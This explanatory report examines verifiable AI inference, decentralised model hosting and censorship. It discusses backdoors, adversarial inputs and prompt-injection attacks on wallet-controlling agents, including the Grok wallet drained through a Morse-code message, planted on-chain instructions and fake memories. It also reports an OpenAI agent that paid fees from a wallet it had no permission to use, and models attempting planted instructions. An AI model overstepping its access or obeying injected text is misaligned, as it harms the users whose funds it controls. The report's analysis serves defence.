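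One of Polymarket's largest disputes, in a $237 million market in 2025, was over whether Ukraine's president had worn a suit. Judge could have guaranteed that everyone who re-ran the case got the same ruling. But the bettors would still have needed to agree beforehand on what counts as a suit, which photographs to show the model and which model to use.

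## Is an answer trustworthy once its computation is proved?

Even if the small lender receives a flawless proof with every answer, it still doesn't know whether the applicant's stated income is plausible. The answer's reliability also depends on how good the model is and whether the bank statements are genuine, and the proof covers neither.

### What a proof leaves open

The proof shows that the operator has weights θ that match the published commitment c (Commit(θ) = c), and that those weights turn the prompt x into the answer y (f_θ(x) = y). Neither equation refers to anything outside the computation. If the prompt includes the claim that an applicant earns $9,000 a month, the proof is valid whether or not the claim is true.

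Peng and colleagues distinguish proofs of inference from proofs of testing and training. A proof of testing shows that a reported score came from the committed model and a declared set of test data. A proof of training shows that the weights came from a declared procedure and data set. An operator can therefore prove the inference behind every answer without showing how well the model performs or how it was trained.

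An answer with a valid proof can still go wrong in several ways.

- The model may make a factual error, for instance by counting a transfer between the applicant's own accounts as income.
- The model may be biased and rate two identical applications differently because of the applicants' names. One proof covers one application, so it cannot reveal a pattern.
- The model may contain a backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off. Someone might have trained it to approve any application containing a certain odd phrase. A commitment fixes the weights from the day the operator publishes it, along with any backdoor they already contain.
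- The prompt may contain an attack. An applicant could add white text on a white background to a bank statement, telling the model to call the income plausible. This is prompt injection, and the proof covers the prompt exactly as the model received it, hidden text included. Documents that a model retrieves from the web carry the same risk. Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, reports that the security company Zscaler found websites hiding text meant to push AI agents into crypto payments.
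- The prompt may contain false data. For smart contracts, which rely on others for outside data, this is called the oracle problem.

Backdoors are especially hard to find by testing. If one ordinary prompt in a million contains the trigger, a test with 1,000 prompts has about a 0.1% chance of including it. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues showed in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) how a trainer could build a backdoor that nobody could find by querying the model, unless they could break a digital signature scheme.

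### A wrongful liquidation with valid proofs

Suppose a borrower deposits ten tokens worth $2,200 each in a lending contract and borrows $12,000. The contract uses a committed model to check whether the collateral still covers the loan, with a prompt to output "liquidate" if the debt exceeds 80% of the collateral's value. The debt is about 55% of the $22,000 collateral, so the loan is safe. Then a fault in the price feed lowers the reported price to $1,400 per token.

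1. The contract writes a prompt containing the debt, the number of tokens and the reported price, and records the prompt's hash. At $1,400 each, the tokens are worth $14,000, and the debt is 86% of that.
2. The operator runs the model, which answers "liquidate". For this prompt, that is the correct answer.
3. The contract checks the proof. The weights match the commitment, the prompt matches its hash, and the answer follows from both.
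4. A liquidator, someone who repays a failing loan in exchange for discounted collateral, pays the $12,000. The contract hands over tokens worth 5% more at the reported price. That is $12,600, or nine tokens.
5. The price feed recovers. The nine tokens are worth $19,800, so the liquidator has gained $7,800 at the borrower's expense.

*AZR* warns about a wrong model output that nobody detects. A proof would expose the output if the operator had faked it, but in this case the operator ran the model correctly. Challengers who re-run the model also get "liquidate", a TEE signs the same answer, and a panel of other models would probably agree, since they would all be given the same price.

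The borrower has little chance of undoing the sale, because no one can reverse a transaction once it is final, and the liquidator may have sold the tokens long before then. The borrower would get the money back only if the liquidator agreed to return it or if compensation came from other funds. Ethereum's users rewrote their ledger in 2016 after a large theft, but they are unlikely to do so for one loan. The contract could wait an hour before selling, but if the price had really fallen, the collateral might by then be worth less than the debt.

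### False prices on live platforms

Two lending platforms made wrongful liquidations of this kind in early 2026. Both used fixed rules instead of an AI model, but they depended on outside data in the same way.

On 10 March, Aave liquidated 34 accounts that should have been safe. The Block's *Aave suffers oracle glitch, triggering $26 million in unfair wstETH liquidations* (2026) traces the fault to a mismatch between a ratio and a timestamp in the settings of Aave's price system, CAPO. CAPO limits how fast a token's reported price can rise, so that attackers cannot inflate it, but the mismatch made it produce a false price. According to Rekt's *Aave*, the bad setting took effect within one block, with no human review. Omer Goldberg, founder of Aave's risk adviser Chaos Labs, put the loss at 345 ether and promised full reimbursement. That is far less than $26 million, presumably because the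 sales also paid off the borrowers' debts.

A month earlier, Moonwell had priced cbETH, a token backed by staked ether, at $1.12 instead of about $2,200. The lower figure looks like the token's value in ether, with the conversion to dollars left out. Protos' *DeFi, meet Claude* reports that borrowers lost 1,096 cbETH to liquidation. Web3 Is Going Great's *Moonwell lending protocol suffers $1.78 million loss after second oracle misconfiguration* reports that other people rushed to exploit the price and that the platform ended up with $1.78 million in debts that no collateral covered. Anthropic's Claude had helped write the faulty code, and proof of that would not have made the code correct. The security auditor who first blamed Claude later said that senior developers could have made the same mistake.

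Moonwell's risk manager soon cut borrowing of cbETH almost to zero. But Yellow's *Oracle Bug Wipes $1.78M From Moonwell Lending Platform* explains that correcting the price feed required a vote and a mandatory delay. These rules stop anyone from quietly changing a contract, but they also slow repairs.

Contracts can reduce the oracle problem by taking the median of several price sources. If five sources report $1,400, $2,190, $2,200, $2,205 and $2,210, the median is $2,200 despite the false $1,400 report. This would not have helped Aave or Moonwell, whose errors came from how the platforms themselves handled prices. Attackers can also move the market that the sources measure. Yellow reports that in January an attacker took about $4 million from Makina Finance by distorting a price with a flash loan, a loan taken out and repaid within a single transaction.

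### Models that serve as a contract's rules

In *The promise and challenges of crypto + AI applications* (January 2024), Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin described a further danger in contracts where a model acts as the rules, for example by judging disputes. If the model is closed, users cannot inspect it, and the contract is no better than a centralised service. If it is open, attackers can download it, search on their own machines for inputs that fool it, and then use those inputs against the live contract.

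Suppose a simple model calculates a score from 1,000 numbers, each with a weight of +0.1 or −0.1, and approves a loan if the total is above zero. An attacker with a copy of the model knows the weights, and can change every number by 0.05 in the direction that raises the score, for a total increase of 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 5. An attacker without a copy who guesses the directions would typically move the score by only √1,000 × 0.1 × 0.05, or about 0.16, and would lower it half the time.

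Zero-knowledge proofs can hide the weights while still showing that the committed model ran, and even that its training followed agreed rules. Buterin objected that proofs add a lot of computation to models that are already expensive to run, and that attackers can often fool a model by querying it, without seeing the weights. He added that hiding too much makes it easier for whoever chooses the training data to poison the model.

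The objection about cost is much weaker now that FlashProve can prove a one-word verdict without revealing the weights, but the objection about queries still holds. In the example above, an attacker who can see the scores can learn every weight with only 1,001 queries by changing one number at a time. Language models are far more complicated, but attackers can train an imitation on the model's answers and practise attacks on it, or keep trying new wordings.

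A contract could make an attack harder by charging for each query or accepting inputs only from approved sources, but someone then has to decide which sources to approve. A conventional company can patch its model the day an attack appears, while a contract bound to one commitment stays vulnerable until its owners change it.

### Attacks on agents with wallets

Attackers have already used inputs like these to take money from AI agents. On 4 May 2026, an X user drained a crypto wallet belonging to Grok, xAI's chatbot. The trading service Bankr had created the wallet automatically, and anyone who could get Grok's X account to post an order could control it. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* explains that the attacker first sent the wallet a digital collectible that unlocked its transfer functions. According to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556*, the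 attacker then asked Grok to translate a Morse code message and pass it to Bankr's bot. The bot carried out the order in the message, which was to send three billion DRB tokens, worth between $150,000 and $200,000.

OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) attributes the theft to the way the AI interpreted its input, and finds no flaw in the smart contracts. The theft only required Grok to translate a Morse code message correctly, so a proof of its inference would have been valid. Bankr says it recovered about 80% of the funds, but CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* points out that recovery after such a transfer depends on the recipient, public pressure or the police.

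Attackers can also leave instructions on the blockchain itself. *SoK* (2026), a review of agents in commerce, lists token names, contract descriptions and the notes attached to transactions as places to put them. An agent that reads this text while choosing a trade may follow the attacker's instructions. *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories* (2025) describes planting false records in the memory that a wallet-controlling agent keeps between conversations. The attacker then doesn't need to be present when the agent acts on those records, and every later proof would still be valid, with the false records included in the input.

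Newer models resist many of these attacks. *Proof-Gated Signing* (2026) gave two Claude models, Opus 5.5 and a smaller Haiku model, ten wallet tasks each, six of which contained planted instructions. Both models ignored a fake invoice and a fake trading pool. Haiku tried to follow two other planted instructions, but a safety filter stopped it. Both models proposed sending money to a fake bridge (a service for moving tokens between blockchains) that appeared in documentation they had read. Each model attempted each task only once, so the results are weak evidence of how often such attacks succeed. The models knew they were on a test network, which may have made them more careful.

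The paper's defence is a program that checks each transaction against fixed rules before the wallet signs it. This program and a simple list of approved recipients both blocked the bridge deposit, while AI judges allowed an equivalent one. For a wallet, limiting where money can go may therefore be more useful than proving which model generated the request to send it.

An agent can also misuse a wallet when nobody is attacking it. *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) describes an internal OpenAI model that had to test a trading app in June. When it failed to get free test tokens, it paid the fees from a wallet it had no permission to use. The tokens had little real value.

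### Carrying an audit over to the live service

A proof can show that the model in service is the one that somebody tested, though it cannot make that model good. Without such a proof, a provider could submit a strong model for an audit and serve customers a cheaper one. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to link the tested model to the one in service.

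1. The provider publishes a hash of the secret weights, runs the model on a test set and proves each answer.
2. The provider publishes the score with the proofs, all of which contain the same hash.
3. A customer later asks for a proof of an answer from the live service and checks that the hash matches.

The provider can answer the customer immediately and prove the answer later, or prove only the answers that someone challenges. This would suit the lender, which could ask for proofs of a few doubtful decisions.

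Publishing every answer a model gives on a test lets outsiders look for problems the provider did not report, such as worse results for one group of people, but competitors could train a copy of the model on those answers. An additional proof can hide the answers and reveal only the score, but then outsiders can't check the answers for bias.

South and colleagues could prove outputs from only very small models. Proving one answer from an image classifier with 19,800 weights took 3.1 seconds, while proving one token from a language model with 250,000 weights took 46 minutes and required a 219 GB key. Sable makes much larger tests affordable. At its speed and price, proving 1,000 answers of 4,096 tokens each from a 32-billion-weight model would take about 26 hours on one GPU and cost $64.

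### Choosing the test after the commitment

A provider who knows the test questions in advance can train a model to do well on them. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, therefore have the provider commit to the weights before the auditor chooses the test texts. The provider then proves the model's loss on those texts, which measures how poorly it predicts each next token:

L = −Σ log p(next token | preceding text).

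If a model assigns probabilities of 0.5 and 0.25 to the two correct tokens, its loss is −ln 0.5 − ln 0.25, or about 2.08. Better predictions give a lower loss. An auditor can test for bias by comparing the losses on texts about two groups, or check whether the model memorised a private document by looking for an unusually low loss on it.

For a 512-token text, Liang and colleagues estimate a proving time of 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights, and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. They added up separate measurements of each type of operation on artificial data rather than timing complete audits. The method tests the finished model and doesn't show how anyone trained it, although the paper's title calls it a proof of training.

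*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to prove the training as well. The provider commits to the training data and the weights, then proves that training on that data produced those weights. Anyone can then propose a question about the data or the weights, and the provider proves the answer without revealing either.

| Audit | Model | Estimated cost |
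|---|---|---|
| Does a recommender hide a certain item? (within 5 percentage points) | small film recommender | $0.42 |
| The same question, within 1 point | small film recommender | $10.59 |
| Do the training images resemble a copyrighted one? | small image classifier | $108 |
| How would recommendations change with different training inputs? | small film recommender, trained twice | $8,456 |

The work required rises steeply with precision because the number of samples is N = ln(2/δ)/(2ε²), where ε is the permitted error and δ is the chance of exceeding it. With δ at 10%, an error of 5 points needs 600 samples and an error of 1 point needs 14,979, about 25 times as many. Proving the training is much harder to extend to large models. For a classifier with 3.5 million weights, a single training step on one image took up to 328 seconds to prove.

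Waiwitlikhit and colleagues warn that their method does not protect against poisoned data. If someone slipped a backdoor into the training set, the provider could still truthfully prove that the model was trained on that set, and an auditor would have to know what to look for to find the backdoor.

Auditors who trust a chip maker can use a TEE, which is faster. *Attestable Audits* (2025) runs safety tests on Llama 3.1 inside one. The TEE hides the model from the auditor and the test questions from the model's provider, then signs the result for a public register. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) recommends full zero-knowledge proofs for occasional audits, and sampling or TEEs for services that handle a constant stream of requests.

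All of these methods depend on the quality of the test. South and colleagues write that a proved evaluation is "only as useful as the evaluation itself". If an AI judge grades the answers, its preferences can distort the score. In a pilot for *Who Verifies the Benchmark?* (2026), AI judges changed some of their scores after learning which model had written an answer. The paper proposes grading answers blind and recording the scores on a blockchain before revealing the models' names. This would expose any later change to a score, but a poor set of questions could still measure the wrong thing.

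### Finding the source of an error

Proofs also narrow down who is responsible when something goes wrong. In the liquidation example, the borrower might suspect that the operator had swapped the model or invented the answer. The proof rules out both, and the recorded prompt shows a price of $1,400 when the market price was $2,200. If the price feed signs its reports, the borrower can also show who supplied the false number.

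The proof gives the borrower evidence that a court or an insurer could check without seeing the model's weights. Otherwise, the operator could blame the price feed while the feed's owner blamed the model. The proof doesn't settle who has to pay, since the feed's owner may be anonymous or may have disclaimed liability. Aave's customers were fortunate that the platform identified the fault within hours and chose to compensate them.

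## Is AI on a decentralised network harder to censor or shut down?

A provider that proves every answer can still retire the model, close the small lender's account or obey an order to cut off service. Decentralised networks are meant to remove that risk, because no single company runs the service. But each request still needs the model's weights, machines to run them, a blockchain to record the transaction, a way to pay, and usually a website or marketplace to bring in customers. A government or company that cannot block one of these may be able to block another.

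### The withdrawal of June 2026

The strongest recent case for advocates of decentralised AI concerns Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026. Three days later the US government ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign staff, from using them. The Commerce Department did this by requiring an export licence, according to *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026). Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog called export law a "strained fit" for this order, since Anthropic hosted the models and did not send them abroad.

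The government acted after Amazon researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model the company tested could write the same code, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese developer Moonshot. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day.

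A letter from the US government took Fable 5 away from hundreds of millions of people within hours. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government had by then given only verbal evidence of the problem. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that developers now need approval in practice, although the official framework is voluntary. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) points out that the government has not published that framework, so outsiders don't know which models it covers.

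A decentralised network could not have kept either model available, because it did not have the weights. It could have offered only the open-weight models of the time, which ordinary hosts were also free to serve.

Those models were some way behind closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag from the day a publicly available closed model first reached its benchmark score. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was level with Fable 5 and 177 days behind. Kimi K3.1 Pro already scored higher than Fable 5 when its weights came out on 4 November, but that was 145 days after the government's order, and the shutdown had lasted only 19 days.

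How far open models lag behind closed ones depends on the measure. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. A comment on *How far behind are open models* puts DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model from April 2026, about five months behind Google's Gemini 3 Pro and eight to nine months behind OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro. These figures leave out models that laboratories have built but not released, so the true lag is longer.

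### Weights

A developer can keep its model's weights private, and a government could try to ban their publication. Once the weights are published, they are much harder to block. Download sites can remove the files, as they do in Delphi Digital's imagined ban on GLM-6, but nobody can delete the copies people already have. US rules have so far not restricted published weights. According to *The Open-Weight Paradox*, a January 2025 rule on exporting model weights exempted those already public, and the government rescinded the rule that May.

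Large models are hard but not impossible to share. Kimi K3, which Moonshot launched in July, has 2.8 trillion weights (Shen, 2026, *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*). At four bits per weight, that is 1.4 terabytes, which would take about 31 hours to download at 100 megabits a second. People who got it from strangers would also have to worry about tampering, such as an added backdoor. If a fingerprint of the original weights were recorded on a blockchain, they could check their copy against it even after the official page had gone. But this doesn't require a blockchain, because the fingerprint is short enough to print in a newspaper.

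### Machines

Kimi K3 would need at least 18 H100s with 80 GB of memory each, or 59 gaming cards with 24 GB each, not counting the memory needed for the conversation. Few volunteers have that much hardware, so a network would have to split the model between them or use data centres.

Splitting models across machines has improved since the experiments with Petals. Delphi Digital describes a demonstration in which c0mpute ran GLM-5.2, a model with 744 billion weights, on seven workstation GPUs in six US states. It produced about 30 tokens a second, fast enough to read along with. The project's code was days old, the demonstration did not test many users at once, and Kimi K3 is nearly four times as large as GLM-5.2. Still, the demonstration suggests that people could run some large open-weight models even if hosting them in data centres were banned.

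Keeping prompts private makes it harder to protect the network from being shut down. As the attacks on secure hardware showed, a TEE in a stranger's home offers weak protection, and the main remedy is to have someone certify which building each machine is in. A government could use that list of locations to start shutting down the network. Machines in homes are harder to find, but their owners may be able to read the prompts. Splitting the model across machines does not solve this problem. Delphi Digital cites research that reconstructed prompts with over 90% accuracy from the numbers that pass between machines.

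As advocates say, a decentralised network has no central authority for a government to give orders to. But a government can make it illegal for anyone to serve a particular model, and each operator then has to decide whether to comply. Nobody has tried this with an AI network, but the US did something similar to Ethereum in 2022.

### How Ethereum's operators responded to sanctions

Tornado Cash is a set of smart contracts that pools deposits to hide who is paying whom. North Korean hackers used it to move stolen money, and in August 2022 the US Treasury barred Americans from dealing with it. The Treasury could not delete the contracts, so people could still use them as long as Ethereum's operators kept processing the transactions.

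Specialist companies called builders assemble most Ethereum blocks. Services called relays pass the blocks to the validator whose turn it is, which picks one. The Block's *Ethereum's OFAC-compliant blocks fall to 27%* reports that about 80% of blocks came through channels that left out sanctioned transactions by November 2022, and that the share later fell to 27%. Many of these businesses complied with the sanctions even though they operated independently of one another.

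It has since risen again, on a similar measure. In a one-day snapshot from August 2026, MEV Watch, which campaigns against filtering, attributed 38.7% of relay deliveries to relays that filter. This is not exactly the share of blocks, because several relays can deliver the same block. The Treasury lifted the sanctions on Tornado Cash in March 2025, but other addresses remain on its list.

Filtering of this kind delays a transaction but doesn't stop it, since one willing builder can include it. If a share c of blocks leaves the transaction out, and the blocks are independent, it waits for 1/(1 − c) blocks on average. The chance that it misses n blocks in a row is cⁿ. At the table's 12 seconds per block, a minute is five blocks and an hour is 300.

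| Share of blocks that filter | Average wait | Chance of missing a one-minute deadline | Chance of missing a one-hour deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27% | 16 seconds | 0.1% | almost zero |
| 39% | 20 seconds | 0.9% | almost zero |
| 80% | 1 minute | 33% | almost zero |
| 99% | 20 minutes | 95% | 5% |

The delay would hardly matter to an operator waiting to be paid, but a borrower trying to add collateral before a contract sells what is already posted might lose it. The figures also support using long challenge windows, because filtering would have to be almost total to keep a challenger out for seven days. That could happen if validators with most of the stake refused to build on any block containing the challenge, which is a much stronger form of censorship than leaving it out of their own blocks.

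*How Censorship Resistant Are Decentralized Systems?* (Liberty Street Economics, 2025), a summary of research at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, examines why some of the ten largest validators between 2020 and 2023 resisted censorship. The top two, with about 40% of all blocks, kept accepting blocks that contained Tornado Cash transactions. These blocks paid 15 to 23% less in fees, so the validators' motive was not financial. The researchers conclude that the network's resistance depended on a few large businesses that valued censorship resistance.

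This weakens the claim that economics alone keeps a decentralised system honest. Resistance to censorship also relied heavily on one builder, Titan. From August 2023, Titan supplied nearly all the blocks with Tornado Cash transactions that the top two accepted. Three years later, it built 54.1% of blocks in MEV Watch's snapshot. If Titan changed its policy, filtering could suddenly become much more common.

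Ethereum's developers plan to limit builders' power with FOCIL, a system in which a committee lists transactions that the next block must include. Spiesberger (2026), in *Accountable Transaction Inclusion Lists*, calculates that an attacker could bribe the whole committee to omit a transaction for less than €2 per block, because its members lose nothing by leaving one out. Under Spiesberger's alternative, a builder who ignores the list forfeits the entire block reward, which makes censorship over several blocks about ten times as expensive. In July Spiesberger expected FOCIL in late 2026, but that now looks unlikely because Ethereum's next upgrade is not yet on a test network.

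Other chains can be easier to control. *MEV in Binance Builder* (2026) reports that only approved builders may submit blocks on Binance's chain, and that most validators operate behind private connections that favour the main builders.

An AI network would probably fare worse than Tornado Cash if 80% of its operators complied with a ban. A Tornado Cash transaction needs space in only one block, but a model needs computing power for as long as it is answering. The remaining 20% of operators could keep the service running at about 20% of its former capacity. If the network had split the model across machines, it would also have to find new machines for every missing piece.

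### When the whole chain stops

Bittensor stopped processing transactions in July 2024. Thieves had used a tampered software package to steal about $8 million of its coins, and the Opentensor Foundation, which ran the validating machines, put the chain into a "safe mode". This protected users from further theft but also showed that one organisation could halt the network. The foundation still controls the three keys that authorise changes to the protocol.

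Solana, another blockchain that several AI projects use, has more validators but also depends on relatively few of them. Its blocks become final only if validators with two thirds of the stake vote for them, so anyone controlling more than a third can prevent finality. EconoTimes' *Solana Avoids Major Outage as Validator Stake Remains Concentrated* (2026) describes Fidelity research that found about 20 validator identities together held more than a third. Validators with about 29% of the stake relied on one internet network.

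On 12 August 2026, a routing failure disconnected about 90 Solana validators for 33 minutes. The chain kept running but came within about 4.5 percentage points of losing finality. Its last major halt, in February 2024, lasted about five hours. Neither incident involved censorship, but a government or hosting company that disconnected the same 90 or so validators would have the same effect as the routing failure.

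If the blockchain halted, the machines running the model could keep answering, because prompts and answers travel over the ordinary internet. Their owners would have to be willing to work without knowing when they would be paid, and challengers could not dispute a false answer until the chain came back.

### Payment

Many networks accept USDC, a coin pegged to the US dollar and issued by the US company Circle. Circle can freeze the coins at any address, and in 2022 it froze those at addresses on the Tornado Cash sanctions list. A network that takes USDC is therefore about as exposed to a US order as one that takes bank cards. Darkbloom accepts USDC and also uses Stripe, a conventional payment company.

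A network's own coin has no issuer that can freeze a customer's balance in this way. But most people have to buy it on an exchange, which must follow the law and can stop selling it. If it did, customers would need to find private sellers. The lender could probably do that, though its accountants and bank might object.

### The marketplace

Phala's loss of traffic in November shows how much a network can depend on the company that sends it customers. According to Miller, Phala lost 40 to 75 billion tokens a day, which had been most of its private-inference traffic. Miller thinks OpenRouter cut Phala off over the breach of its servers.

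OpenRouter's removal of Phala was a reasonable security decision, not censorship, because customers' prompts were at risk. But OpenRouter could remove Phala just as quickly if a government told it to, and neither Phala's blockchain nor its secure hardware would prevent that. Customers could still use Phala directly if they knew about it and were willing to change their software.

Chutes and Darkbloom also get customers through OpenRouter. Delphi Digital lists OpenRouter among the companies that would comply with the ban it imagines, so both networks would lose a major source of customers when they were supposed to be most useful.

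Some projects avoid this dependence. AntSeed lets buyers and sellers find each other through a directory spread across their own machines, with no company approving the listings. Prompts travel over encrypted connections that do not pass through a company server. However, some sellers only resell access to ordinary AI services, and those services can cut them off. Payments are also in USDC, which Circle can freeze.

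### What a blockchain adds to a downloaded model

The simplest way to keep using an open-weight model is to save a copy and run it. A user who does this doesn't need a marketplace, a coin or anyone's permission, and nobody else sees the prompts. However, the user's hardware limits which models they can run. The $6,950 machine among Dragos's examples could run a modest model but not Kimi K3.

A small lender could also rent the hardware. At an assumed $2.50 an hour each, 18 H100s would cost $45 an hour, even when idle. That is expensive for a lender with a few applications a day, so it would do better to buy tokens from a host that shares its machines among many customers. Open weights also give it several hosts to choose from. Moonshot had to stop taking subscriptions three days after launching Kimi K3 because it ran out of computing capacity. Publishing the weights would let other organisations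 run the model too, as Krywko (2026) explains in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*.

The lender can protect itself against most outages by keeping accounts with two hosts. If each is down 0.5% of the time and their failures are independent, both are down 0.0025% of the time, or about 13 minutes a year. A legal ban would affect both hosts at once if they were in the same country, so one of them should be abroad.

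People can share machines without a blockchain. Petals did it with volunteers, and MeshLLM, built by developers linked to the payments company Block, connects machines directly without a central server or a coin. But such projects have no way to pay strangers for their hardware and electricity. A blockchain can do this without a bank or a payment company, at least for customers who already hold the coin. This matters if a model is too big to run at home and every reputable host has stopped offering it. Otherwise, a backup copy and a second host give the lender most of the same protection with less trouble.

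### The cost of a service that nobody can stop

While Fable 5 was offline, Anthropic trained a filter against the reported technique and applied it to every user at once. It also keeps customers' data from Fable for 30 days to investigate misuse. The new filter blocks harmless programming requests more often, and the stored data is a target for thieves, but these measures let the company respond when something goes wrong.

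Once a model's weights are public, nobody can withdraw them. A developer can publish a safer version, but people can keep using the old one and retrain it to remove its refusals. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 report in which the open-weight model GLM 5.3 turned fixes for Firefox security flaws into working attacks on six releases, at a cost of about $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had published the fixes in the browser's code but had not yet sent them to users. The developer of a closed model could block requests for such attacks and suspend the accounts behind them.

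Most of the misuse risk comes from publishing the weights, since an attacker with a few thousand dollars can rent a GPU and run the model without any blockchain. A decentralised network adds to the risk by serving people who cannot get the hardware or whom other hosts have banned. Conventional hosts of open-weight models can watch for misuse and close accounts, whereas a network that hides prompts from its operators also hides evidence of crime. Victims may have no company to sue, only pseudonymous operators who each ran part of a model and could not tell what it was being used for.

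Delphi Digital answers that the models will spread anyway, and that leaving the best ones to a few companies is itself dangerous. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank with no interest in selling coins, shares the second concern. It warns that a president could secretly give one political party early access to a new model before an election, or hold back a company's model to help a competitor. It has no evidence that either has happened, but argues that secret rules make such abuses possible.

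Its remedy is for Congress to pass a law letting the government restrict a model temporarily, subject to public disclosure and court review. Anthropic also accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a fair and transparent process. Such a law would protect users of closed models, which no decentralised network can do, while preserving the government's power to stop dangerous models.

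Advocates can reply that copies of open-weight models beyond a government's reach would be valuable if that government ignored the law. But a release of weights can't be undone if it proves to be a mistake, whereas the mistaken shutdown in June ended after 19 days. Open-weight models trail closed ones by a few months, which gives software makers some time to fix the flaws that the newest models can find. After that, anyone with the weights and enough hardware can look for the flaws that remain.

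## Can a centralised provider give the same guarantees without a blockchain?

A single company doesn't need a blockchain to prove which model it ran or to stop its own staff from reading prompts. But it cannot protect its customers from an order like the one that took Fable 5 offline.

### Proving which model ran

A proof like FlashProve's involves only the provider and the customer. No laboratory offers such proofs yet, partly because of the GPU time they take.

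Customers of a closed service also never see the system prompt the provider adds or the sometimes lengthy reasoning the model does before answering. Song lists ways the provider can save money on this hidden work, such as dropping the start of a long conversation, cutting the reasoning short or reusing an old answer to a similar question. A useful proof has to rule out these shortcuts without revealing the hidden text.

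Re-running the model takes less computation but doesn't suit a closed laboratory, because the checker would need the weights, the hidden prompt and the random seed. The laboratory could use a TEE instead, but Song points out that this would limit it to chips that support the right kind of attestation, which excludes Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium.

Hosts of open-weight models have an easier task, since anyone can compute the fingerprint of published weights. Tinfoil (2026), a company that runs models in TEEs, publishes a commitment to each model's weights and ties it to the server. The customer's software can then check on every request that the server is using those weights. Tinfoil knew of no other host that offered this. The Center for Cryptography and Distributed Systems and the company LambdaClass have proposed CommitLLM, in which a host keeps its normal GPU software but commits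 to each run so others can audit it later.

Customers learn less from a fingerprint when the weights are secret. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (2026) explains that a valid proof shows only that some set of weights matches the fingerprint and produces the answer within the declared architecture. The paper's attack uses weights that fit a large architecture but take almost no work to compute, so a provider could pass off a much smaller computation as a large model. Customers would still need an audit of the model behind the fingerprint.

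Even so, a fingerprint that differs from last month's shows that the provider has changed the model, and different fingerprints for the same product show that two customers are using different models. To notice this, customers have to be sure they all see the same list of fingerprints.

### How a transparency log works

A transparency log is a public record that its operator can add to but cannot secretly rewrite. Websites prove their identity with certificates, which approved companies issue and record in such logs. In 2015 Google found in these logs a certificate for google.com that it had never requested. A Symantec business had issued it, and after further problems Google's browser stopped accepting Symantec's certificates.

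An AI provider could log its models in a similar way.

1. The provider adds the fingerprint of each new model version to the log.
2. The log's operator hashes the entries into a Merkle tree and publishes the root.
3. Independent organisations, called witnesses, check that the new root extends the last one they signed, and then sign it.
4. The provider sends the customer's software the fingerprint, the hashes that connect it to the root, and the witnesses' signatures. For a log with a million entries, this takes about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.
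5. Anyone can read the whole log and look for versions that the provider never announced.

The witnesses' check takes little work. Suppose the log contains entries A and B, so its root is H(A, B), where H is the hash function. After the operator adds C and D, the new root is H(H(A, B), H(C, D)). A witness who kept the old root needs only H(C, D) to confirm that the new root includes the old one. If the operator had replaced B, hashing the old root with H(C, D) would not produce the new root, and the witness would refuse to sign.

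Suppose the provider wants to show auditors a good model and give the small lender a cheaper one. If it logs both fingerprints, anyone reading the log can see the second. If it keeps two versions of the log, it needs witnesses to sign both. If there are ten witnesses and the customer's software requires seven signatures, two conflicting versions need 14 signatures in total. At least four witnesses must then sign both, which an honest witness never does.

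Ethereum relies on the same arithmetic. Finality requires votes from validators with two thirds of the stake, so two conflicting final histories would require validators with at least a third of the stake to vote for both. The main difference is that Ethereum can penalise those validators by confiscating their deposits.

If four witnesses colluded, the lender would see seven valid signatures and suspect nothing. It would discover the fraud only by comparing its root with another customer's. The double signatures would then prove which witnesses had cheated.

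| | Log with witnesses | Ethereum |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of recording one fingerprint | almost nothing, once somebody pays to run the log | about 45,000 gas, or 12 cents |
| Delay | usually seconds, until enough witnesses sign | about 12 seconds for a block, 13 to 19 minutes for finality |
| Who can write | anyone the operator accepts | anyone who pays the fee |
| Who can rewrite | the operator, with enough colluding witnesses | validators with enough stake, or users who agree to change the rules |
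| Penalty for signing two histories | loss of trust | loss of stake |

The 12-cent figure is based on a fee of one gwei per unit of gas and an ether price of $2,750, roughly its price in early October. That cost is trivial for a model that changes every few weeks. A provider could also hash a million answers into one tree and record the root for the same price. A company could therefore use a blockchain as its log without decentralising anything else. The stronger reason to prefer witnesses is that they are simpler, since the customer's software only has to check a few signatures from named organisations.

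### Private inference at the large companies

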